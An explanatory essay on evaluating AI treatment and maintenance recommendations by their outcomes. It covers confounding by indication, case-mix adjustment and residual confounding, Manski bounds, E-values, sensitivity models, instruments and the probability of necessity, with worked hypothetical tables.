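# Judging AI recommendations by their outcomes when the cases differ

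## What it means for a recommendation to have worked

AI systems now recommend actions in many fields, such as giving a patient a particular drug or replacing a part in a compressor. People who buy or regulate these systems want to know whether the recommendations work. Experts can judge whether the advice looks sound, or someone can check what happened to the patients and compressors afterwards. The second method is called outcome-based verification. It is difficult because people follow some recommendations and not others, often for good reasons, and those reasons tend to affect the outcome as well.

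Research on medical AI has mostly relied on expert opinion. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, reviewed 789 evaluations of large language models that dealt at least nominally with treatment, and found that 702 used guidelines or human judgement as the standard of truth. They object that agreement with experts doesn't establish accuracy. Their example is HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which GPT-4.1 grades answers to health questions against criteria that clinicians wrote. On 5,105 judgements of factual accuracy, GPT-4.1 agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with one another. Kaul and Khurshid showed that these judgements are equally consistent with GPT-4.1 being right 66.2% of the time and the clinicians 87.6%, or with GPT-4.1 always being right and the clinicians being right 78.5% of the time.

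Official documents can mislead too. Kaul and Khurshid based a test question on a published case of a woman whose pancreatitis resolved after her doctors gave her ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug. Google's Gemini model checked the possible answers against the drug's official label and accepted "ineffective" as correct, because such labels don't cover unapproved uses. But one recovery is weak evidence, since her pancreatitis might have subsided without the drug. Kaul and Khurshid give the right answer as "effective, with low certainty".

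### One outcome per case

A recommendation worked if the case did better than it would have done otherwise. Statisticians express this through potential outcomes, which are the results a case would have under a given action, whether or not anyone takes that action. If Y(1) is a patient's outcome with the recommended drug and Y(0) is her outcome without it, the drug's effect on her is Y(1) − Y(0). If she gets the drug, her doctors see Y(1), but nobody ever sees Y(0). Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

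Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022) used the records of more than 4,000 maintenance contracts for industrial equipment in *Prescriptive maintenance with causal machine learning*. Each contract had run at one frequency of preventive maintenance, so the provider never learned how many breakdowns the same machine would have had at a different frequency.

Evaluators therefore compare cases that got the action with cases that did not, and use each group's average outcome to estimate how the other group would have fared if it had been treated the same way. The comparison is fair only if the two groups would have fared equally well, on average, under the same action.

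Someone also has to decide which outcome counts. Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, gives the example of statins, which lower cholesterol. A statin may prevent a stroke but also cause muscle damage or diarrhoea, and patients differ in how willing they are to put up with these side effects. An evaluator who counts strokes may therefore conclude that advice to prescribe worked, even if the patient, weighing the side effects too, thinks it failed. The examples below count deaths or breakdowns to keep the arithmetic simple, so they don't address this problem.

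### How the groups come to differ

Case mix is the make-up of a group of cases in severity, age, other illnesses or faults, and whatever else affects the outcome. Lisa Iezzoni's chapter in *Performance Measurement for Health System Improvement*, by Smith, Mossialos and colleagues, traces arguments about case mix back to 1863, when Florence Nightingale published figures showing higher death rates in London hospitals than in provincial ones. Critics replied that many provincial hospitals refused the dying, while city hospitals took everyone. In 1986 the US Medicare agency published hospital death rates beside the rates its risk model predicted. The most extreme hospital was a hospice, where 87.6% of Medicare patients had died, against a predicted 22.5%.

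A difference in case mix causes confounding when the factor that differs affects both which action people take and how the case turns out. In intensive care, the standard medical example, doctors often give a treatment to the patients in most danger, who die more often than other patients with or without it. Sjoding, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care studies?*, simulated a treatment that multiplied the odds of death (deaths divided by survivals) by 0.6, a large benefit. In their high-confounding scenario, patients near the bottom of the risk range got the treatment 15% of the time and patients near the top got it 85% of the time. A raw comparison of treated with untreated patients gave an odds ratio of 1.6, so the treatment appeared to increase the risk of death when it actually reduced it.

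A service provider who knows that one type of machine fails often will schedule more maintenance for it. Vanderschueren and colleagues warn that this biases any comparison made from past contracts, because the heavily maintained machines can break down more than the others even where maintenance prevents breakdowns. When the reason for choosing an action also predicts the outcome, epidemiologists call it confounding by indication. It makes the action look worse than it is if people reserve the action for bad cases, and better if they take it mainly in easy ones.

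Selection bias is a separate problem that arises from which cases enter the data or the comparison. Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an intervention*, describe AI models that look for structural heart disease in an electrocardiogram, a cheap and common recording of the heart's electrical activity. Confirming the disease takes an echocardiogram, an expensive ultrasound scan, so developers know whether a patient has the disease only if a doctor had already ordered one. The disease is not equally common among patients who never had the scan, and a model's record in the scanned group may not carry over to them. A repair firm has the same problem if it learns of a failed repair only when the customer comes back, because some customers will have gone elsewhere. *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias in general-population and selected-sample treatment effects* points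 out that analysts can also create the bias themselves, for instance by dropping every case with an incomplete record. Vanderschueren and colleagues use "selection bias" differently, to mean the uneven scheduling of maintenance, which is confounding in the sense given above.

### Three questions that sound alike

"Did the AI's recommendations work?" can mean at least three things, and evidence on one of them may be worth little on the others.

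Someone may be asking whether following the advice helped in the cases where people followed it. Answering this means comparing each case's outcome under the advised action with its outcome under a stated alternative, and averaging the difference over those cases. The alternative needs stating because a drug can work better than no treatment but worse than the drug the doctor would otherwise have picked.

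Or the question may be whether having the AI available helped. Answering it means comparing the decisions people make with the AI to those the same people would make without it, across all cases, including those in which they ignored the advice. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, separate this effect from the accuracy of the advice, since a person may selectively ignore accurate advice. Their data come from bail hearings in a Wisconsin county, where a scoring formula recommended either cash bail or release without a deposit. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in about 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it, and in about 25% when the judge had. Because the net shift was so small, even excellent advice would have had little chance to change outcomes.

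The remaining possibility is to ask whether the AI's policy would beat current practice. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025), in *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*, define the value of a policy π as V(π) = E[Y(π(X))], where X is the information recorded about a patient at the time of the decision. This is the average outcome if everyone got the action the policy assigns. Where no AI was in use, the value of current practice is the average outcome in the records. The value of the AI's policy is harder to estimate, because the records lack the outcome of the AI's choice for every patient who was treated differently. Gutman and colleagues argue that a system need not estimate the effect correctly for each patient, as long as patients do better on average than they do now, and that it may decline to advise where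 its estimates are uncertain. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* likewise treats the comparison with usual care as the key question, ahead of how accurately the AI identifies risk.

Usual care here means what clinicians actually do, which often differs from the guidelines. Kaul and Khurshid cite large studies that found roughly 55% to 60% adherence to guidelines. An AI that only repeated the guidelines would therefore be a real change from usual care in many hospitals, for better or worse.

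An invented case shows how much the answers can differ. An AI recommends a drug for 100 patients, and the drug prevents ten deaths among them. Their doctors would have prescribed it to all 100 anyway. The same AI advises against the drug for another 50 patients, five of whom would die without it, and the doctors overrule the AI every time. For the first 100 patients, following the advice saved ten lives compared with withholding the drug. Having the AI available made no difference to anyone. Handing the decisions over to the AI would have led to five more deaths. Conversely, a good policy can fail to help anybody because the staff switch it off.

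### A useless recommendation that seems to save lives

Comparing cases where people followed the advice with cases where they did not can be badly misleading about whether following it helped. In a hypothetical example, an AI recommends a treatment for 2,000 patients, and doctors follow the recommendation for half of them. The doctors tend to follow it in routine cases and do something else when the patient looks very ill, so 800 of the 1,000 patients in the "followed" group are mild cases, compared with 200 of the 1,000 in the other group. Whatever anyone does, 5% of mild cases and 30% of severe cases die, so the advice has no effect. The counts below are expected numbers, without chance variation.

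| | Mild cases | Deaths among mild | Severe cases | Deaths among severe | All deaths | Raw death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice followed | 800 | 40 | 200 | 60 | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |
| Advice not followed | 200 | 10 | 800 | 240 | 250 of 1,000 | 25% |

The 15-percentage-point difference in raw death rates does not show that ignoring the AI multiplies the risk of death by two and a half.

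Case-mix adjustment is statistical correction for recorded differences between the groups. Its simplest form has two steps. The evaluator works out the death rate at each level of severity within each group, and then averages those rates using the same weights for both groups. Of the 2,000 patients 1,000 are mild and 1,000 severe, so each level gets a weight of one half. Both groups come out at 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%, and the false benefit disappears. (The formal conditions under which adjustment succeeds belong to the theory of causal inference. The example meets them because severity is the only thing that matters and the evaluator knows it exactly.)

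Real records are less accurate. Suppose the staff who enter severity get it right only 80% of the time, equally often for mild and severe cases and equally often in both groups. Of the 800 mild patients in the "followed" group, 640 are recorded as mild and 160 as severe. Of the 200 severe patients, 160 are recorded as severe and 40 as mild. So 680 patients are recorded as mild, and their expected deaths are 5% of 640 plus 30% of 40, or 32 + 12 = 44. The same calculation gives the rest of the table.

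| | Recorded as mild | Deaths (rate) | Recorded as severe | Deaths (rate) | Adjusted death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice followed | 680 | 44 (6.5%) | 320 | 56 (17.5%) | 12.0% |
| Advice not followed | 320 | 56 (17.5%) | 680 | 194 (28.5%) | 23.0% |

The record again lists 1,000 mild and 1,000 severe patients, so the weights are still one half each. The adjusted rates are (6.5% + 17.5%) / 2 = 12.0% and (17.5% + 28.5%) / 2 = 23.0%. The false gap has shrunk from 15 points to 11. An evaluator who reported that the benefit "persisted after adjustment for severity" would be describing the calculation accurately, even though the advice is worthless.

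Residual confounding remains, meaning confounding left after adjustment because a factor was unrecorded or badly measured. In the table, 40 of the 680 patients recorded as mild in the "followed" group (6%) are really severe, compared with 160 of 320 (50%) in the other group. The evaluator wrongly believes that these two sets of patients are alike.

### Why more data does not close the gap

Adjusting for a badly measured yes-or-no factor typically gives an answer between the raw one and the true one. Peña (2020), in *On the Monotonicity of a Nondifferentially Mismeasured Binary Confounder*, proved that this must happen if two conditions hold. The errors in the record must be unrelated to the action and the outcome once the true factor is fixed, and the average outcome must move in the same direction with the recorded factor in both groups. The example satisfies both, since death rates rise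 with recorded severity whether or not the doctors followed the advice. Peña also drew 10,000 random set-ups, and in 94% of them the adjusted result fell between the raw and the true one. It was typically nearer the raw one, which fits the example, where 11 of the 15 points remained after adjustment. Peña concedes that random set-ups are not a sample of real hospitals, so the 94% is only a rough guide to practice.

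Even if the staff recorded severity correctly 90% of the time, the adjusted rates would be 14.0% and 21.0%, leaving 7 points of the original 15-point difference. *Considerations related to vaping as a possible gateway into cigarette smoking* quotes an earlier warning that error rates as low as 10% can prevent adequate control of confounding.

Collecting more cases does not help. Twenty thousand patients with the same errors in their records would give the same 11 points with a narrower margin of error, so the result would look more convincing. Sjoding and colleagues found this in simulations that varied the quality of the severity score used for adjustment, measured by how often it ranks a patient who dies above one who survives (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). With a score of 0.70 and a treatment that had no effect on deaths, about half of the simulated studies of 1,000 patients found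 a statistically significant harm when confounding was low, and nearly 90% did when it was high. In studies of 10,000 patients, the share rose quickly to 100% as the score got worse. Scores of 0.76 or better generally protected against this false result in one simulated population, but another required 0.85.

The hospice example showed that a risk model can miss the factor that matters most. Iezzoni quotes the health researcher Richard Lilford and colleagues, who use the term "case-mix fallacy" for the belief that a comparison is unbiased because someone has adjusted it.

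### What would remove the rest

In the 2,000-case example, an evaluator who knew the record's error rate could remove the remaining 11 points without knowing any single patient's true severity. Let m be the true number of mild patients in the "followed" group. The record lists 680 as mild, so 0.8m + 0.2(1,000 − m) = 680, which gives m = 800. Of the 100 patients who died in that group, 44 were recorded as mild. If d is the number who were really mild, 0.8d + 0.2(100 − d) = 44, which gives d = 40. The death rate among mild patients is therefore 40 out of 800, or 5%, as it should be. The same calculation for the other group gives 10 deaths among 200 mild patients, also 5%, so the apparent benefit disappears. *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* makes a similar point about a badly measured exposure: an analyst who knows how the measurement errors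 behave can correct the bias, but the estimate becomes less precise.

The correction depends on an accurate error rate. An evaluator who believed the record was 90% accurate when it was 80% accurate would still find a false benefit of about 8 points. The error rate must also be the same in both groups, and the same for patients who died as for those who lived. It would not be if, for example, a nurse wrote "severe" more readily after a patient had deteriorated. To find the rate, someone has to establish the true severity of a sample of cases by a more accurate means than the record.

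All of this assumes that the evaluator knows which factor to worry about. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* reports that routine data often lack information on lifestyle, disease severity, over-the-counter medicines and whether patients took what their doctors prescribed. If one of these missing factors drove the decisions, studying the records more closely would not reveal it. Weisenthal gives the example of socioeconomic status, a confounder that might be missing from a study of statins. The estimate would then be wrong, and the data alone would not show the error.

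With confounding by indication, the missing factor may never have been recorded. *The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement*, a reporting guideline for drug research, notes that the choice of treatment depends on the prognosis that a professional privately expects for the individual patient. To remove the confounding that remains after adjustment, an evaluator would need to know what the doctor or mechanic noticed that led them to take or refuse the advice, and how strongly that observation predicted the outcome.

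## What outcome records can establish in theory

If an evaluator managed to record everything the doctors noticed, outcome records could show whether the advice worked, provided they met two further conditions. Statisticians say that records identify an effect when, given the analyst's assumptions, only one value of the effect fits them. The textbook *CAUSAL INFERENCE* (2024) sets out three conditions that together identify an action's average effect from records of ordinary practice. Assuming these conditions amounts to treating the records as if a lottery had assigned the action, with odds that depended only on recorded features of the case.

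### The conditions

The records must include every confounder, so that among cases with the same recorded features, those that got the action and those that did not had the same prospects on average. Epidemiologists call this conditional exchangeability, and economists usually call it unconfoundedness. The records can leave out some of what influenced the decision. For example, surgeons match donor hearts to patients by tissue type, but an evaluator can ignore tissue type if it has no bearing on who dies.

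The records must also have overlap, meaning that every kind of case had some chance of receiving each action. If surgeons gave a new heart to every patient in critical condition, nobody could learn from the records how such patients do without a transplant. The problem gets worse when an AI recommends actions that people rarely take. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, notes that if old records don't cover the situations a new policy leads to, no quantity of them can guarantee an improvement without further assumptions.

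Finally, the actions must be well defined. *CAUSAL INFERENCE* describes two hypothetical trials of the same operation with the same written protocol. In one, experienced surgeons operate on the high-risk patients and almost nobody dies. In the other, surgeons take patients regardless of risk, and many die. "Followed the advice" can likewise cover different treatment, since one doctor may give the recommended drug at once and another two days late. "Did not follow the advice" is usually even vaguer, because it covers everything else the doctors might have done.

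Many AI systems advise on a series of decisions, such as how much fluid to give a patient every few hours. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) state in *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* that exchangeability and overlap then have to hold at every decision, given everything that happened before it. They also warn that when a hospital forbids an AI to use a variable, such as a patient's socioeconomic status, developers often delete it from the old records too. If the variable influenced both the doctors' past decisions and the outcomes, deleting it hides a confounder and biases the evaluation, so the evaluator should keep it even though the AI will not use it.

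### The adjustment formula and its weighted form

When the conditions hold, case-mix adjustment gives the average outcome if every case got action a. The formula is

E[Y(a)] = Σ E[Y | A = a, L = l] × Pr(L = l), summed over all values of l.

Y(a) is the potential outcome under action a, and E means an average. A is the action a case received, L is its recorded features, and l is one combination of those features. E[Y | A = a, L = l] is the average outcome among cases with features l that received action a, and Pr(L = l) is the share of all cases with those features. An evaluator calculates the formula for the recommended action and for the alternative, then takes the difference.

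The same quantity has a weighted form:

E[Y(a)] = E[ 1(A = a) × Y / Pr(A = a | L) ].

Here 1(A = a) equals 1 if a case received action a and 0 otherwise, so only cases with that action contribute. The divisor is the probability of receiving action a, given the case's recorded features. This is the propensity score for the recommended action and one minus that score for the alternative. Dividing by this probability gives more weight to cases that received an action unlikely for cases with their features.

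*CAUSAL INFERENCE* illustrates both forms with 20 invented patients, 12 of them in critical condition. Two-thirds of the critical patients die with or without a heart transplant, and so do a quarter of the others, so transplants make no difference. The overall death rate is still higher with a transplant (seven of 13, or 54%) than without one (three of seven, or 43%), because nine of the 12 critical patients get a transplant, compared with four of the other eight. The adjustment formula corrects for this and gives a death rate of 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 50% with or without a transplant.

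Weighting also gives the 50% without a transplant. Critical patients had a one-in-four chance of going without, so each of the three who did counts as four patients, and the two deaths among them count as eight. The four untreated patients in better condition had a one-in-two chance, so each counts as two, and their single death counts as two. That makes ten deaths among 20 patients. The two forms always agree when there is overlap, because the share of each kind of patient who got the action cancels out. When overlap is thin, one patient's outcome can swing the whole result, because a patient who had a 1% chance of the action she received counts as 100 patients. Importance sampling, which evaluators use to score an AI's policy on old records, relies on the same kind of weight.

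### One table, several explanations

An evaluator can check for overlap by looking for kinds of case that only ever received one action, but there is no such check for exchangeability. If the hospital in the hypothetical example of 2,000 patients had kept no record of severity, the evaluator would see 100 deaths among the 1,000 patients whose doctors followed the advice and 250 among the other 1,000. These exact figures could arise in at least three ways. Hidden severity might explain the whole difference while the advice does nothing. The two groups might have been alike, so that following the advice cuts the death rate from 25% to 10%. Or the advice might be harmful, if the patients whose doctors followed it were so healthy that only 5% of them would have died under some other treatment.

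To choose between them, the evaluator would have to know how the patients in the "not followed" group would have fared if their doctors had followed the advice, which nobody observed.

### Bounds without assumptions

The economist Charles Manski asked what an evaluator can establish from the records without assuming anything about the missing outcomes. Tabarrok (2008) sets out the derivation in *Manski Bounds*. A death rate must be between 0% and 100%, so the evaluator fills in the missing outcomes with each extreme in turn.

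In the 2,000-patient table, half the patients had doctors who followed the advice, and 10% of them died. Of the other half, 25% died, but we don't know how many would have died if their doctors had followed the advice. It could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. If every doctor had followed the advice, the overall death rate would therefore have been between 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0% = 5% and 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 100% = 55%. If no doctor had followed it, the rate would have been between 0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 0% = 12.5% and 0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 100% = 62.5%. The effect of following the advice on the death rate is therefore between 5 − 62.5 = −57.5 percentage points at best and 55 − 12.5 = +42.5 points at worst.

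This range is always 100 points wide, because every case is missing exactly one of its two outcomes. It therefore always includes zero, so the records can't show whether the advice helps or harms. They do halve the range of possible effects, which without any data would run from −100 to +100. *Optimizing Patient Placement in Normal Care Units* (2026), a hospital study, applies the same formulas separately to patients with different recorded features, and each of those ranges is also 100 points wide.

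An assumption about how the doctors chose can narrow the range. Suppose the evaluator assumes that patients in the "followed" group were at no greater risk than the others, whichever treatment they got. Then at least 10% of the "not followed" patients would have died if their doctors had followed the advice, and at most 25% of the "followed" patients would have died if theirs had not. The most favourable effect the advice could have had is now the raw difference between the groups, 10 − 25 = −15 points, while the least favourable stays at +42.5.

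Different assumptions can lead to very different answers. Tabarrok works through data on 13,197 young offenders in Utah that Manski and Nagin analysed. Courts sent 11% of them to residential treatment, and 77% of those reoffended within two years, compared with 59% of the rest. Among offenders with at least two earlier referrals to the courts, residential treatment changes the reoffending rate by between −4 and +13 percentage points if judges chose whichever option was more likely to prevent reoffending. If judges sent the worst offenders to residential treatment, the range is −65 to +2. The first range allows for little benefit and the second for little harm, but the data can't show which assumption about the judges is right.

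Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, describe it as a law that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. The only alternative to assumptions is a different kind of data. They also saw no sign that machine-learning systems would handle missing outcomes better than people do. However well an AI reasons, its records don't include outcomes that nobody observed. Economists often report ranges that allow for missing outcomes, but Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, complains that such ranges remain almost entirely absent from medical journals.

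### The E-value

Instead of ruling hidden confounding out, an evaluator can work out how strong it would have to be to explain the result. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, proposed the E-value for this purpose. It rests on a limit that Ding and VanderWeele (2016), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, had derived for the damage an unrecorded factor can do. Let D be the largest ratio by which the factor raises the risk of the outcome, and let T be the largest ratio by which the factor is more common in one group than in the other. The factor can then distort the risk ratio between the groups by at most

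B = D × T / (D + T − 1).

The E-value is the answer when D and T are equal and just large enough to explain the whole association. Setting both to x and B to the observed risk ratio RR gives x² / (2x − 1) = RR, or x² − 2RR·x + RR = 0. The larger solution is

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

This applies to a risk ratio above 1. For a ratio below 1, the evaluator first takes its inverse.

VanderWeele and Ding calculate E-values for research on breastfeeding. In one study, babies fed only on formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as babies fed only on breast milk, after adjustment for family income and several other factors. The E-value is 7.2, so a hidden factor would need a strong link with both feeding and death to explain the result. The end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect is a risk ratio of 1.8, which has an E-value of 3.0. Other research linked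 breastfeeding to a lower risk of childhood leukaemia, with a risk ratio of 0.80. That association was highly statistically significant (p < 0.001), but its E-value is only 1.8, so a fairly weak confounder could have produced it.

An E-value can be large even when the advice is worthless, as it is in the 2,000-patient table. The risk ratio there is 10% / 25% = 0.4, whose inverse is 2.5, so the E-value is 2.5 + √(2.5 × 1.5) = 4.4, which many readers would find reassuring. But severe patients are six times as likely to die as mild ones and four times as common in the "not followed" group, so B = 6 × 4 / (6 + 4 − 1) = 2.7, which is more than enough to produce a ratio of 2.5. Whether a factor that strong exists depends on the hospital and can't be determined from the formula. In medicine, how ill the patient looks will often be that strong a factor.

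How much an E-value tells us also depends on what the evaluator has already adjusted for. An E-value of 2.5 means more in a study that adjusted for income, education and occupation than in one that adjusted only for whether the mother went to college, because the hidden factor must have an effect beyond that of the factors already included. The E-value covers only confounding, and VanderWeele and Ding point out that it leaves out measurement error, selection bias and missing data. Its advantage is that it is easy to calculate. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (Zhang and Small, 2026) likewise offers a check that any reader can make with just a published estimate and its confidence interval.

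### Sensitivity models

A sensitivity model assumes a limit on hidden confounding and gives the range of effects that remain possible. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a common version, the marginal sensitivity model. This model assumes that knowing the hidden factor would multiply or divide a case's odds of receiving the action by no more than a number Λ (the Greek letter lambda). If Λ is 1, there is no hidden confounding.

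In the 2,000-patient table the overall odds that doctors followed the advice are 1 to 1. With Λ = 2, the true odds for any patient lie between 1 to 2 and 2 to 1, so the probability lies between one-third and two-thirds. A patient's weight is one divided by that probability, and therefore lies between 1.5 and 3. To find the result least favourable to the advice, the evaluator counts each of the 100 deaths in the "followed" group three times, which gives 300 deaths among 2,000 patients, or 15%. Each of the 250 deaths in the other group counts 1.5 times, which gives 375 deaths, or 18.75%. (The survivors' weights adjust so that each group still stands for all 2,000 patients.) Even then the advice appears to save lives. The same calculation for other values of Λ gives these ranges:

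| Λ | Probability that doctors followed the advice, depending on the hidden factor | Effect on deaths, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −15 |
| 2 | 33% to 67% | −30 to −3.8 |
| 2.5 | 29% to 71% | −36.8 to 0 |
| 4 | 20% to 80% | −46.9 to +9.4 |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | −57.5 to +42.5 |

The advice still appears beneficial at any Λ below 2.5. In the example, doctors followed the advice for 80% of mild patients and 20% of severe ones, so the true value of Λ is 4. An evaluator who chose 2 would wrongly conclude that the advice saves at least 3.8 lives per 100 patients.

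The result therefore depends on how the evaluator picks Λ. Jin and colleagues leave out each recorded feature in turn, measure how much the estimated odds of the action change, and assume that the hidden factor matters about as much as the recorded ones. *Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unobserved Confounding with Survival Outcomes* (2025) recommends a similar comparison but says that a plausible range is hard to justify. The comparison is least reliable when confounding by indication is strong, because a doctor's impression of the patient may matter more than any recorded feature.

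The amount of hidden confounding an analysis allows for can change which policy looks best. Jin and colleagues reanalysed data on a US job-training programme. When they ignored hidden confounding, the resulting policy recommended training for nearly everyone. As they allowed for more of it, the recommendation narrowed to people with more education but low past earnings. For Head Start, the US preschool programme, ignoring hidden confounding led to a recommendation to enrol no children, whereas allowing for it favoured children from poorer families whose mothers had less education.

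When an AI makes many decisions in a row, allowing for hidden factors weakens the conclusions much more. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes tests on the treatment of sepsis in intensive care and on a trial involving autistic children. The limit, called Γ (gamma), is again on how much a hidden factor can change the odds of an action. Comparisons between policies held up with Γ above 5 when a hidden factor could affect only one decision, but became uninformative at about 1.5 when it could affect every decision. A rough explanation is that the factors multiply, so 1.5 at each of ten decisions becomes about 58.

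*Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026) replaces such a number with the analyst's assumptions about which stages may have hidden confounding and which changes in a patient's condition are possible. The method then gives the narrowest range of average outcomes that those assumptions allow. But it also assumes that the hidden factor acts within a single stage. A patient's frailty would break that assumption if it influenced a doctor's decisions day after day, and such lasting factors are common in hospitals.

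### Instruments, proxies and negative controls

An instrument is something that changes which action people take, affects the outcome only through that action, and is unrelated to the hidden confounders. If the AI sometimes went offline for maintenance on randomly chosen days, comparing patients who arrived on those days with the rest would show the effect of having the advice available, even without any record of severity. If the outages tended to happen on busy nights, the comparison would fail, because patients may do worse on those nights anyway.

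Jin and colleagues note that credible instruments are hard to find. Even a valid one with two values generally identifies the effect only for the cases whose action it changed. Nobody can pick those cases out in advance, and a different instrument would change the action for different ones. In the Utah data, court district can serve as an instrument because districts differed in how often they used residential treatment. If the district did not affect how well the treatment worked, the true effect must lie within every district's range. For offenders with at least two earlier referrals, Tabarrok reports that this narrows the effect to between +2 and +6 points if judges were trying to prevent reoffending, and to between −62 and −11 if they were sending away the worst offenders. The two assumptions now give contradictory answers.

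Proxies are recorded variables that reflect a hidden factor. For example, how often nurses checked on a patient might indicate how ill she looked. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) combines proxies with instruments and data from several sources to estimate how a policy would perform somewhere new. The method requires completeness, which means roughly that the proxies vary with the hidden factor closely enough to carry all the relevant information about it. The analyst must also know which variables affect which. Both requirements are hard to check when nobody has observed the factor. *From algorithms to action*, a commentary on prediction models in cancer care, concludes that instruments and proxies may reduce the problem without removing it.

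A negative control is an outcome or exposure that should show no effect. The evaluator of a heart drug might compare how many patients in each group had broken a bone in the year before the AI gave its advice, since the advice can't have affected those fractures. If the "followed" group had far fewer fractures, its patients were probably less frail to begin with, and the difference in deaths is suspect.

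A clean result from a negative control is weaker evidence, since the control may miss the confounder that matters. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) compared adjusted estimates of a new software feature's effect with the results of an experiment. The estimates matched the experiment for general device performance, but no method matched it for a specific kind of performance. The suggested explanation is a hidden factor that confounded only the second outcome. A negative control affected by the same things as general performance would not have detected that factor.

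### Accurate predictions can lead to worse decisions

AI systems often base their recommendations on predictions. Checking a prediction against what happened is much easier than estimating the effect of following a recommendation, but a good record of prediction is not evidence that the recommendations work. *From algorithms to action* illustrates this with a model that uses how fast tumours grew before treatment to predict how long patients with advanced lung cancer will live. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. A doctor might then decide that these patients won't live long enough to benefit from radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the doctor would be withholding it from the patients it helps most.

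In a hypothetical example, patients with fast-growing tumours live six months with radiotherapy and three without, while patients with slow-growing tumours live twelve months with it and eleven without. When everyone gets radiotherapy, the model correctly predicts a shorter life for the fast-growing group. If doctors then use the model to withhold radiotherapy from that group, those patients live only three months. The model still ranks patients correctly, and the gap between the groups has widened from six months to nine. A study done after hospitals adopted the model could therefore find it highly accurate even though patients were dying earlier because of it.

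van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, describe similar traps in real models. One of them, PREDICT, estimates the risk of cardiovascular disease over five years and uses data from more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes medication for high blood pressure, it gives a risk of 15%. Changing the entry for medication to "no" lowers the risk to 11%. An AI that searched for the entry with the lowest predicted risk would tell her to stop taking her pills. The likely explanation is confounding by indication, since people who take the medication tend to have had high blood pressure already, and the model includes no record of that diagnosis.

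Leaving treatment out of a model causes a different problem. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a model of deaths from pneumonia that gave patients with asthma a low risk, probably because hospitals had treated them intensively. Hospitals had hoped to use such predictions to decide whom to send home, which could have endangered those patients. In each of these examples, the model predicts what happens if doctors carry on as before, but the decision requires a prediction for each option, which van Geloven and colleagues call "prediction under interventions". Outcomes can directly test the prediction for an option only in the patients who got that option, so estimating the option's effect from ordinary records again requires exchangeability.

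### Whether the treatment saved this patient

Patients, doctors and courts often want to know about a single case, such as whether a patient who took the recommended drug and survived would have died without it. Even a perfect randomised trial usually can't answer that. Suppose a very large trial finds that 30% of untreated patients die and 20% of treated patients die. The drug lowers the death rate by ten percentage points. But the trial shows only one outcome for each patient, so its results fit different mixtures of patients whom the drug saves, kills or doesn't affect. The table gives the two extremes for every 100 patients.

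| Type of patient | Drug kills nobody | Drug kills as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Survives with or without the drug | 70 | 50 |
| Survives only with the drug | 10 | 30 |
| Survives only without the drug | 0 | 20 |
| Dies with or without the drug | 20 | 0 |

In both columns, 30 patients die if nobody gets the drug and 20 die if everyone does. Let s be the number who survive only with the drug. The 30 who die untreated include all s of these patients, so s is at most 30. The drop of 10 deaths equals s minus the number whom the drug kills, so s is at least 10. If everyone gets the drug, 80 patients survive, so between 10/80 = 12.5% and 30/80 = 37.5% of treated survivors owe their survival to it. A larger trial of the same kind would not narrow this range.

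Statisticians call this share the probability of necessity. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) defines it as the probability that, in a treated case where the outcome occurred, the outcome would not have occurred without the treatment. Even the highest possible value here is below one-half, so any given treated survivor would probably have lived without the drug, although the drug clearly saves lives. The share is exactly 12.5% if the drug never kills anyone, an assumption called monotonicity that may be false for a drug with serious side effects. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) uses the same four types of patient to calculate how many people strong antibiotics might help and how many they might harm.

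Other evidence can narrow the range. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses partial knowledge of what causes what. Records of ordinary practice can also help, through a formula by Tian and Pearl that *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) restates. Suppose that outside the trial, doctors decide which patients of the same kind get the drug, and 90% survive. Those who would die with or without the drug die whatever the doctors choose, so they make up at most 10% of patients. Since 30% die without the drug, at least 20% must be patients who survive only with it, and the lower limit rises from 12.5% to 20/80 = 25%. The records are informative here because the doctors knew something about their patients that played no part in the trial's random assignment, and the same private knowledge confounds a comparison of treated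 and untreated patients.

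## Tests of case-mix adjustment against randomised results

Nobody can tell from the records alone whether case-mix adjustment has removed the confounding. But if researchers have also run a randomised trial on the same question, an evaluator can check the adjusted result against the trial's, because random assignment leaves only chance differences between the groups. If the two results differ by more than chance would explain, either the adjustment failed or the two studies measured different things. Researchers have made such comparisons for stroke treatments, other medicines and Facebook advertisements.

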